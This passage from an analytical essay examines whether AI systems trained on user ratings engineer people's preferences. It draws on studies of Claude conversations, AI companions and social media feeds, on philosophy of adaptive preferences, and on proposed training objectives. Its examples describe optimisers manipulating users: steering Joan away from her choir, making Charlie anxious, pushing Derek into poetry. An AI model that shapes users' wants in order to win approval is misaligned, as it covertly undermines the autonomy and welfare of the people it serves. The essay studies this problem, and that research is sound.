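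Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Some, for example, had sent a partner a message that Claude had written, and then told Claude "it wasn't me".

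Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings do not show that users changed their minds. The low ratings come from different conversations, in which some sign of the harm had already appeared. The researchers identified these conversations partly by users' expressions of regret, so the users' dissatisfaction is unsurprising. Anthropic adds, in its own account of the research, that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

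False beliefs were an exception. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation still gave more thumbs-ups than average, presumably because they did not know the belief was false. Asking for ratings later would therefore help when people come to regret following advice, but not when they never discover that they were deceived.

Whether such approval affects training depends on how developers use it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude produce 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, then selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So the preference model did not favour such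 answers the way users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them.

### Does liking fall while wanting persists?

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, the pleasure of having it, and wanting it, the urge to seek it out. In addiction, a person can keep pursuing something she enjoys less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI companionship.

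Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the AI by directly adjusting the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and humorous, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it was invested in the user.

People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions fell slightly. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, they still rated them 4 points higher. Only about half of this change came from fading appeal, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

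The evidence on wanting is more mixed. People with relationship-seeking AI were sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. But most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They may have become more attached to it, or the question about parting may have meant more to them because the parting was final. People with relationship-seeking AI also expressed more interest in future AI companionship at the end, by 5.8 points. Kirk and colleagues then let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent chose to. On average, this choice did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and colder versions.

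The researchers compared each person's trends and found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, because ratings drift for many reasons, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking AI instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

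People most enjoyed a moderately relationship-seeking AI and also became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off. A developer who adjusted an assistant's warmth to get the best ratings would therefore probably end up near the setting that produced the most attachment, without intending to. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that setting.

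Nobody measured whether the wanting lasted after participants stopped using the AI. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. A relationship-seeking AI had no significant effect on their interest in AI companionship (a difference of 1.3 points). One conversation apparently doesn't produce a lasting effect, but the trial doesn't show how long the effect of a month's use would last.

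### Mood, loneliness and people who seek affirmation

Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with the colder versions, though this benefit shrank over the month. It did not improve their emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection), which Kirk and colleagues measured by combining standard questionnaires. After four weeks, the differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations respectively. The margin of error for social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely.

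The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group was better off and the emotional group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent better, but they did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no difference in emotional well-being between their assistants.

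An average over the general population could hide a benefit for lonely people. Kirk and colleagues cite accounts of AI companions reducing loneliness and even suicidal thoughts. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Other forum users worried that constant validation encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends.

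These posts explain why someone might want an agreeable assistant, but they can't show that it made the user less lonely. To test that, researchers would have to recruit lonely people and compare having an AI companion with having none, and ideally with having more human company. The trials by Kirk and Ibrahim mainly compared one AI with another, so they could have missed a benefit that every version provides.

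### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media feeds optimised for engagement long before chatbots did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological timeline and with a timeline based on which tweets users said they wanted. The engagement-based ranking selected more emotional and partisan tweets, and more tweets hostile to the other political side, than either alternative. Internal tests at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the chronological one, even though it was a poor match for what users said they wanted.

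The timeline based on stated preferences also had a drawback, because it reduced partisan tweets mainly by showing people less from their political opponents. However, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that when young adults curated their own news feeds, those feeds exposed them to opposing views about as much as an engagement-maximising feed did. The two kinds of feed otherwise differed so much that participants' rankings agreed less with the engagement-maximising order than random orders did.

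What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what participants wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline feed 48 per cent of the time, preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. When participants set out their wishes through a structured manual process instead, they preferred the resulting feeds 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent of the time, a difference that was not significant.

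This evidence shows that people's clicks conflict with their stated wishes, but not that a feed created the conflict, which may have existed before they used it. To show that a feed changes people, an experiment has to follow them over time.

### Accounts that people keep following

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological feed or the platform's algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was 4,965 people, who answered surveys before and after (Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*).

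Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction did not reverse this. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with.

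This may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect from switching off the algorithm. The algorithm may already have changed which accounts people followed by the time researchers removed it. Finding no change after removing a system therefore does not show that the system never had an effect.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a lasting change in preferences. But unfollowing an account takes a small effort, so some users may have kept accounts they no longer cared about. Those accounts would keep supplying conservative posts, which could sustain an opinion without any change in taste. The study also does not show that X's algorithm engineered preferences because doing so was profitable. That would require users whose opinions shifted to have become easier to engage. Engagement rose, but a feed that holds attention better would raise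 it even if nobody's opinions changed.

### How long would a study have to run?

One session is enough to learn whether people like a system at first, but researchers need to observe several weeks of regular use to learn whether people keep liking it. Much of the early appeal of relationship-seeking AI disappeared within 20 sessions.

A change in standards takes longer to establish. Researchers would have to ask people how satisfied they are with their friends, or with anything else they might judge differently, before they start using the system, repeatedly while they use it, and again some weeks after they stop. If satisfaction with friends recovers within a fortnight, the friends had only seemed worse by comparison while people were using the system. A study of two or three months would probably be long enough, provided that it also followed people who use no AI. The three-week study by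 Ibrahim and colleagues covered only the first part of that period.

A reasonable minimum for testing for lasting changes in preferences would be several months of use, followed by six months to a year without the system. No experiment has established exact durations, but people can take about a year to get used to a higher income, so researchers who used a shorter gap could mistake slow adaptation for a permanent change. At the end, they should offer all participants the same options, with accurate information about each, and observe what the participants choose. They should also remove whatever the system left behind, such as the accounts a person follows or an assistant's memory of her, because earlier recommendations would otherwise still shape her choices.

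## What is wrong with being satisfied by engineered preferences?

Even if a study found that an AI system had permanently changed what people want, and that they were content with the result, it would be unclear whether the system had harmed them. Philosophers disagree, and their answers are easiest to compare by applying them to one invented case.

Joan is 58. She used to sing in a choir on Tuesdays and walk with friends at weekends, and she often said she would like to learn Italian, though she never found the time. Two years ago she began using an assistant that learns from its users' ratings. Choir practice sometimes went badly, but she nearly always gave a good rating to a puzzle or a detective series, so the assistant suggested evenings at home more and more often. Joan came to love them. The assistant never lied to her or hid the choir from her. She has now left the choir, seldom sees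 her friends and no longer wants to learn Italian. She rates her life 8 out of 10, up from 7, and would decline if the choir invited her back.

### If the pleasure is real

Hedonists give the simplest answer, that Joan's life is going better for her if she really feels better than she did, wherever her tastes came from. Everyone's tastes came from somewhere, and we don't discount a gardener's pleasure because her parents taught her to like gardening.

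A hedonist can still find fault with the assistant. Joan's 8 may reflect a change in how she uses the scale. Even if it doesn't, the right comparison is with the life she would otherwise have had, and two more years of singing might have brought her to a 9. Her pleasure now depends on a single product, and the choir has lost a singer. But these complaints are about how much pleasure there is, how long it will last and who gets it. If the assistant had found the most pleasant life open to Joan without making anyone else worse off, a hedonist would have no objection to the way it changed her.

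*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) revives an argument from the ancient Stoics and Epicureans that wanting less is wise. Breakey calls it "Hellenistic Adaptation" when a person loses a desire because, in her situation, having the desire was not making her happy. She has to stop wanting the thing, not just stop pursuing it, but she need not do so deliberately. Getting over a former lover is an ordinary example.

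Breakey lists four ways in which a hopeless desire makes people unhappy. They are disappointed when they fail to get what they want. They feel fear and stress because they can't control the outcome. Some desires are unpleasant in themselves, like an itch. And people spend time and money on a hopeless desire that they could have spent on desires they could satisfy. He denies that giving up such desires leads to an unambitious life, since a Stoic can still attempt difficult things and take satisfaction in attempting them well.

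This is a good defence of many adaptive preferences, but it doesn't apply to Joan's wish to sing in the choir. She easily satisfied that wish every Tuesday, so losing it spared her no frustration. The argument fits her wish to learn Italian better, if she really had no time for it. An assistant that learns from ratings is rewarded for removing either wish, provided that whatever replaces it scores higher.

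The Stoics also valued independence. Breakey quotes Epictetus's warning that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master. Joan's evenings now depend on a company that could double its prices or close down, so a Stoic might think her less free than she was.

### Counting satisfied desires

On the simplest desire theory, you add up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known objection to this theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The doses give you no pleasure, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

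Hardly anyone believes that the drug would improve your life enormously, but the simple theory implies that it would, because over forty years you would satisfy about 14,600 strong desires. On this theory, someone gains whenever she acquires a desire and then satisfies it, even if she is no better off than if she had never had it. An optimiser that used this theory would therefore have good reason to create desires that are easy to satisfy.

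Parfit's remedy was to count only "global" desires, which are about one's whole life, or a large part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without an addiction to one with an addiction they can always satisfy, so on this view the addiction counts as a loss. This works because the drug doesn't change a person's view of her life as a whole. But Joan's view has changed along with her tastes. She now prefers her present life as a whole, while two years ago she would have preferred her old one. Someone still has to decide which judgement counts, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

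The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a more radical remedy in 1998, called antifrustrationism. In his view, a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, and only frustrated desires affect how good things are. We should satisfy the desires people have, but we do no good by giving them new ones and satisfying those. On this view, the addictive drug adds nothing to a life, and taking it is a bad choice if there is any risk that the supply will fail.

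The two ways of counting can be compared on Joan's desires, with invented numbers for their strength.

| Desire | Strength | Two years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sing in the choir | 5 | Satisfied | Gone |
| Walk with friends | 4 | Satisfied | Gone |
| Learn Italian | 3 | Frustrated | Gone |
| Do puzzles | 4 | Not yet formed | Satisfied |
| Watch detective series | 4 | Not yet formed | Satisfied |
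| **Total on the simple theory** | | 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| **Total for an antifrustrationist** | | −3 | 0 |

Joan's score rises on both. The antifrustrationist gives the assistant no credit for her new tastes, but also doesn't blame it for the loss of her old ones, since a desire that no longer exists can't be frustrated. A person who wanted nothing would have a perfect score of zero. Antifrustrationism therefore removes the reward for creating desires but keeps a reward for getting rid of them, as happened with Joan's old tastes.

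An antifrustrationist could reply that two years ago Joan also wanted to remain someone who cared about singing, and that the assistant frustrated this desire even though she no longer has it. But if past desires count, so does a child's abandoned wish to become an astronaut, and few adults are worse off because that wish went unfulfilled. The antifrustrationist therefore has to explain which past desires still matter.

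### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed a compromise in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argued that welfare consists in authentic happiness, which means that a person is satisfied with her life and that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Missing information matters if it would change how satisfied she is, given what she cares about. For example, a woman might be happy for years with a partner who is deceiving her. If knowing the truth would make her see those years differently, her happiness at the time is a poor guide to how well her life was going.

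Joan's satisfaction would fail Sumner's test if her assistant had let her believe that the choir had closed and she would be upset to learn that it hadn't. In the case as described, she has no such false belief, but she may not know that the assistant favoured evenings at home because they reliably earned good ratings. If learning this would make her angry and spoil her evenings, her satisfaction is uninformed. If she would still enjoy them, the only remaining question is whether her satisfaction is autonomous.

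Sumner's view has a practical advantage over views that ignore what people say about themselves. He treats people's judgements of their own lives as authoritative unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. A critic of Joan's life who thinks little of puzzles would still have to point to something she doesn't know or to something wrong with how she acquired her values.

### Preferences formed behind a person's back

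Sumner's condition depends on an account of autonomy, which is the subject of much of the debate about adaptive preferences. Elster thought the fox's change of mind was not autonomous, but he made an exception for what he called character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own wants. For example, someone who moves to the country and works at enjoying life there is planning her character, while someone whose love of the city fades without her noticing is not.

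Elster also observed that people who adapt unconsciously usually belittle what they can't have, while character planners usually learn to value what they can have. Joan looks like a planner by this sign, because she loves her puzzles and has nothing against the choir, but she planned nothing. The sign is unreliable when a system does the selecting, because a system can cultivate a new taste just as well as a dislike.

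Breakey objects that Elster draws the line too sharply. Few people follow a Stoic regimen, but many burn old photographs, tell themselves to grow up, or make themselves leave the house. He sees no reason why this ordinary effort should not count as shaping one's own ends.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster never properly explained why. His own explanation is covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced if a person holds it partly because of something she is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he noticed that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Colburn also discusses Roger Crisp's example of an advertisement that creates an unconscious association, which would seem ridiculous to the buyer if she became aware of it. In such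 cases, the person has not really decided on the preference for herself.

Whether the influence on Joan was covert depends partly on when we imagine telling her about it. If she learned of it today, she would probably keep her puzzles, but that would not settle the question, because a smoker who got addicted before he knew cigarettes were addictive may also keep smoking once he knows. It is more revealing to ask what she would have done if she had known from the start that the assistant would favour whatever scored well, and that she might leave the choir as a result. If she would have switched it off, the process depended on her ignorance, but if she would have kept using it, the influence was unnoticed rather than covert in Colburn's sense. Researchers could test this on real users by telling half of them at the outset how the system chooses its suggestions and checking whether their tastes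 develop differently.

Colburn allows that people may openly choose to have their preferences changed covertly. Someone who has tried and failed to change her own tastes might ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it, and that crucial decision would be her own. So if Joan had asked the assistant to make her a contented homebody by whatever means worked, she would have much less to complain about.

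In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) goes further and proposes that satisfying a preference makes a life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. On this view Joan may gain nothing from her evenings, however much she enjoys them, which is hard to accept. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game and would be worse off if someone stopped her playing. Amy's parents coerced her openly, so her case isn't a direct counterexample to Colburn's proposal. But if they had shaped her taste in secret, she would surely still be worse off without tennis.

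Donald Bruckner is the main defender of adaptive preferences on this point. Breakey reports that Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. On his view, she need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) also argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences.

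Joan would probably pass Bruckner's test, but that would be weak evidence because the assistant has influenced much of what she would draw on when reflecting, including what she has watched, read and talked about for two years. Breakey accepts that adaptation can go wrong when people don't know their options. His example, from Epictetus, is of young women who set their hopes on pleasing men because they see no other way to be happy. Joan remembers the choir, but she doesn't know what she might have discovered in two years of going out. In a fairer test, she would learn about her options and spend some weeks without the assistant before being asked what she wants.

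In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) suggests that preferences are not autonomous if unjust conditions shaped them in the relevant way. This criterion distinguishes a woman who gave up wanting a career because employers refused to hire women from someone who gave up wanting to be a dancer because she was too clumsy. It is less helpful in Joan's case, because one would first have to decide whether the company treated her unjustly.

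### When satisfaction hides deprivation

The Indian economist Amartya Sen raised a different worry, about what people have rather than how their preferences formed. People who have long lived in poverty or subjection may stop complaining and learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Their satisfaction then makes it look as if they need little. Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum propose judging how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be.

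Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She acknowledges that her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted. To avoid telling people how to live, she makes the capability the political goal and lets each person decide whether to use it. A state that followed her would ensure that women could get an education and a job, but would not force them to pursue either.

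The philosopher H. E. Baber replies that most of the people in Nussbaum's examples don't prefer the lives they have. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman in an abusive marriage, who seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad but something a woman had to put up with. Breakey points out that Vasanti has not come to prefer the abuse. She is resigned to it but still hates it, so a desire theorist can say that she is badly off because she isn't getting what she wants. Baber adds that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off if they can satisfy it.

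Joan is not resigned, because she would turn the choir down if it invited her, so Baber's point about Vasanti does not apply to her. Baber's other point does, because taking away evenings she loves would make her worse off now. That is a good reason to let Joan keep her puzzles, but it doesn't justify the process that gave her the taste for them, just as an addict's suffering without his drug doesn't justify getting him addicted.

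Joan is also a difficult case for Nussbaum. The choir still meets ten minutes from her house, so she seems to have kept the capability to sing but doesn't use it. She has lost a capability only if the assistant has weakened her ability to choose, for instance by making her less ready to consider alternatives. Nussbaum has a demanding idea of choice, which emphasises the critical use of reason, but she concedes that many people's reasoning doesn't live up to it. Many people who have never used an assistant would fail her standard too.

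Defenders of objective lists can be blunter. If friendship and music are good for people whatever they think of them, Joan has less of both and is worse off. The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has shown how this kind of judgement can go wrong. Many disabled people say that they have good lives and would not want to be cured, and others dismiss what they say as adaptive preference. Barnes answers that this dismissal assumes what it is supposed to prove. One can treat a disabled person's contentment as a symptom of adaptation to something bad only if one already knows that disability is bad for her. A majority could use the same reasoning to dismiss the contentment of any minority. (Panel studies do find that disability lowers people's average satisfaction, but an average doesn't show that any particular person is mistaken about her own life.)

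Barnes's argument also applies to anyone who calls Joan's life narrow, since plenty of people spend quiet evenings at home and live well. Dale Dorsey generalises the point in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that one needs a theory of welfare to know which adaptive preferences are a problem, because being adaptive does not by itself make a preference a problem. He therefore objects when philosophers use adaptive preferences as evidence that a theory of welfare must be wrong, as they often do.

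Barnes and Dorsey are right that Joan's preferences are not defective merely because they changed with her circumstances. But her case gives us a reason for doubt that Barnes's does not. The assistant tried many suggestions and kept the ones that earned good ratings, whereas nobody selected a disabled person's way of life by searching for whatever would make her call herself satisfied. The assistant's search doesn't prove that Joan is worse off, but it makes her rating much weaker evidence that she is better off, because the assistant would have led her to any life that scored as well.

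### Overruling a contented person

Joan is a competent adult who says she is happy, so anyone who says she is badly off can expect to be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. That objection is strong against taking her assistant away or pressing her to go back to the choir. The company would do something worse still if it secretly reprogrammed the assistant to revive her love of singing, because that would be another covert influence on her.

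But criticising the assistant need not lead to any of these. One can think a process harmed Joan without claiming a right to reverse it, much as one can deplore how Amy's parents treated her and still let her play tennis. A rule about how companies may train their assistants leaves Joan free to do puzzles every evening. It may still be worse for other people, if some of them would knowingly choose an assistant that made them easier to please.

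Breakey thinks adaptive preferences should count when a person gives or withholds consent to what happens to her, but that they are a poor basis for deciding what opportunities other people get. A woman who faces hostile employers may reasonably stop wanting a career, but she would be mistaken to conclude that a career is not worth wanting and that her daughters should not have the chance of one.

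An assistant that learns from many people's ratings makes this mistake. It learns from Joan's good ratings that evenings at home suit people like her, so it suggests them to a new user of the same age who still loves her choir. Respect for Joan's contentment is a reason to let her live as she likes, but it doesn't justify steering other people towards the same life.

### Education, therapy and ageing

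People change one another's wants all the time, often deliberately. *Constructive Alignment* cites schools that try to teach fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns that treat the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation. So changing what someone wants can't be wrong in general, and anyone who objects to Joan's assistant has to explain how it differs from a good teacher.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, presented at a workshop in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change. She holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

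Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it came about, not by whether the new value is good. In one of her examples, a man who finds jazz boring suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. In another, a woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but he directed the process and could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined her ability to do either. Ammann therefore proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself and the more easily she can slow, halt or redirect it.

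In another of Ammann's examples, a recommender system shows someone jazz videos until they become obsessed with jazz. Ammann finds this case mixed. Nobody coerced the viewer, but the viewer didn't seek the change either, and the company had commercial reasons to hold their attention. Joan's case is similar, except that her new tastes also displaced old ones. Joan could have ignored the assistant's suggestions on any evening, but nothing in particular prompted her to notice how they were changing her tastes.

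Ammann calls her account provisional, and it needs some revision. Children don't choose their schooling and can't leave it, yet most people think it legitimate to educate them. One explanation is that good education makes children better able to question what they learned, including what their teachers wanted them to value. Joan's assistant, by contrast, gave her less and less reason to question her evenings. A person can also freely choose a process without knowing where it leads, as when a patient takes a medicine that unexpectedly changes her personality. And someone may reasonably commit to an addiction treatment that she can't stop halfway, so being able to stop at any moment isn't always necessary.

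Therapy fits Ammann's account more easily. The client asks for help, agrees on the aim and can leave. A therapist might well help a lonely client to mind her solitude less, partly by means she doesn't notice. But if he found that clients gave him higher ratings when they saw fewer friends, and let this guide his advice, he would be at fault even if they were all content.

Ageing is the hardest comparison, because it can produce the same life that Joan has. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on how priorities shift with age from novelty and approval towards emotional stability and meaningful relationships. Suppose Joan's twin sister has never used an assistant, but has gradually lost interest in the choir and now spends her evenings on puzzles. Hardly anyone would think something had gone wrong. A defender of objective lists might say that Joan is missing out, but would have to say the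 same of her sister. If Joan has a complaint that her sister lacks, it must be about how her life changed, since the lives themselves are the same.

Some writers on AI safety distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by its method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. This distinction works quite well for beliefs but less well for tastes, which people rarely acquire through argument. Nobody argued with Joan, but she knew that she was getting suggestions. Under this definition the assistant manipulated her, since she didn't fully understand how it worked, but the definition would also cover any bookseller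 who puts the profitable books at the front of the shop.

Sharma and colleagues had to be more specific, because they needed a language model to decide whether conversations with Claude had distorted people's values. Their instructions exempt cases in which the AI helps someone put into words a value she already held, corrects a factual mistake and her values change as a result, or offers a view that she considers before reaching her own conclusion. An outsider can often check these from a transcript. But the instructions also exempt "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption", and a rater who could reliably tell those apart would hardly need the other exemptions. No single conversation would reveal Joan's case, because there is nothing wrong with suggesting a puzzle on one occasion.

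### Recommenders that help form the preferences they serve

Companies usually defend recommender systems by saying that they give people what they want. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as estimating users' preferences and using the estimates to find items that are good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out that this description contains a moral justification, since it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories which decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether these systems have any genuine information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

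The difficulty is greatest when the recommendations help to form the preferences. Suppose that Joan at first chooses the choir and puzzles equally often, and that regular suggestions make her more likely to choose whatever the assistant suggests. It happens to suggest puzzles, and after some months she picks them 80 per cent of the time. The developers check its predictions of her choices and find them accurate. If it had suggested choir events instead, she might now choose the choir 80 per cent of the time, and the developers would also find its predictions accurate. The accuracy of its predictions therefore can't show which of the two lives suits her better.

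Influence of this kind can also benefit people. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can strengthen or weaken users' capacity to be their authentic selves. A teenager in a small town may use a video service to find music or people she had been missing without knowing it, and so acquire a preference that the system helped to form.

To defend Joan's assistant on grounds of welfare, its developers would have to say which of her preferences count. If they choose the preferences she had two years ago, the assistant has served her badly. If they choose her present ones, they need to explain why it counts in the assistant's favour that she likes what it taught her to like, and they need an explanation that Parfit's drug dealer could not also give.

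## Can an objective be written that does not reward engineering preferences?

Nobody has yet written an objective that avoids rewarding engineered preferences and still lets a system do much good. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Some reward influence that people would object to, and the rest are so cautious that the system may often do nothing. Apart from the real-time and final-reward objectives, the other six mostly try to keep a changed person's approval out of the score or to limit how the system can obtain it.

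### Scoring by the preferences a person started with

The most obvious remedy is to let the person judge everything as she was at the start. This is the initial-reward objective:

U_IR = Σ R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where θ₀ is her cognitive state before the system did anything. If Joan's assistant had followed this rule, the Joan of two years ago, who loved her choir, would have scored every evening since. Her new taste for puzzles would have added nothing to the total, so the assistant would have had no reason to cultivate it. Bob is safe too, provided he starts out in his natural state.

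The rule works badly for people who start out with preferences they would be better off revising. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it will show him conspiracy theories for ever. Even if some chance event returns him to his natural state, the best policy under the rule is to convert him again. Holding a person to the preferences they had at one time is called lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a client wants when he first arrives. If he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Retraining it every few months may not help, because a client it has kept in the same frame of mind will ask for the same thing again.

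In the soup-making game, the robot blocked the plates until a player who loved carrying soups learned to love onions. Under the initial-reward objective, it blocks the onions instead. Otherwise, she might put one in a pot on her way back, since it is little trouble and helps the score. Handling that onion would make her like onions more, and she would then want to divide the work differently, so the robot does best under this objective by keeping her away from them.

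A system with no reward for changing people may still change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every further step of that life at −10. The objective counts only the ambitious Derek's scores, so the assistant does best by pushing him into poetry and then urging him on without end. It would do the same if he later scored each step at −10,000.

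The assistant's conduct is partly defensible, because writing mattered more to Derek than being happy, and people often need encouragement to get through something hard. But a friend would eventually listen when he said he wanted to stop, whereas this rule rewards the assistant for talking him out of stopping.

In another of the paper's examples, the same rule produces an engineered preference. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. Judged by his original preferences, this outcome scores a perfect 0, up from −1. Judged by his new ones, it scores −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. So an optimiser that judges outcomes by a person's original preferences can also gain by raising that person's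 reference level.

### The preferences she would have had anyway

People change without any help from machines. The natural-shifts objective allows for this by scoring each step with the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

U_NS = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The inner sum weights each version of Joan by how likely it would have been under inaction. Suppose she had a 30 per cent chance of tiring of the choir by now anyway, as her twin sister did. The version of her that has tired of it gets 30 per cent of the weight when the assistant scores tonight's suggestion. The assistant can follow changes that would have happened without it, but it gains nothing from the approval of a Joan who exists only because of its suggestions.

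This loosens lock-in but still ties her to the life she would have led without the system, which may not be a good one. If a man would have become a compulsive gambler by next spring, a gambler's preferences will determine the score for what the system does for him then, so helping him lose interest in betting may earn it nothing. Derek does no better than before, since he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The news reader would have kept her trust, and so would have scored clickbait above honest news. The system therefore serves her clickbait long after she has stopped liking it.

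A stricter rule forbids the change itself. The constrained objective maximises the real-time score, but only among policies for which

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

so that the person's evaluations develop exactly as they would have under inaction. This removes all influence by definition, and it protects Derek, Charlie and the news reader. But taken literally, the rule also forbids a joke that cheers someone up or a fact that changes her mind. Diana's trainer may never nudge her off the couch. Preventing a change counts as influence too, so if Bob's friends are about to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the system has to let them. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues worked through, the only best policy under this rule was to do nothing.

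### One step ahead, or one ideal judge

A system that looks only one step ahead protects the original Bob, but not the reader of clickbait. If it finds Bob already converted, it keeps him that way. It pushes Derek into poetry, and it frightens Charlie even more than the initial-reward objective does, by raising his target to four. It is also less useful, since a tutor that considers only the next answer cannot plan a course.

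Another option is to judge everything by one chosen set of preferences, θ*. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, suggested using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. If Joan's ideal self would recognise that her assistant had manipulated her, the assistant would get no reward for her present approval.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person into an ideal state and ask what she wants, since some philosophers have required an ideal judge to be omniscient. Developers would have to infer θ* from the actual Joan's choices by deciding which of them were mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that makes this seem impossible without further assumptions. A person's behaviour fits both the theory that she is trying, imperfectly, to get what she wants and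 the theory that she is trying to avoid it. Preferring the simpler theory does not settle which is true. The result will therefore depend largely on the developers' own assumptions, and a company that profits when Joan spends her evenings at home could sincerely conclude that her ideal self likes puzzles.

Even if the developers choose θ* well, the person may not end up with it. If they decide that Derek's truest self is the ambitious one, their system will turn him into someone who is no longer ambitious.

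### A veto for every version of the person

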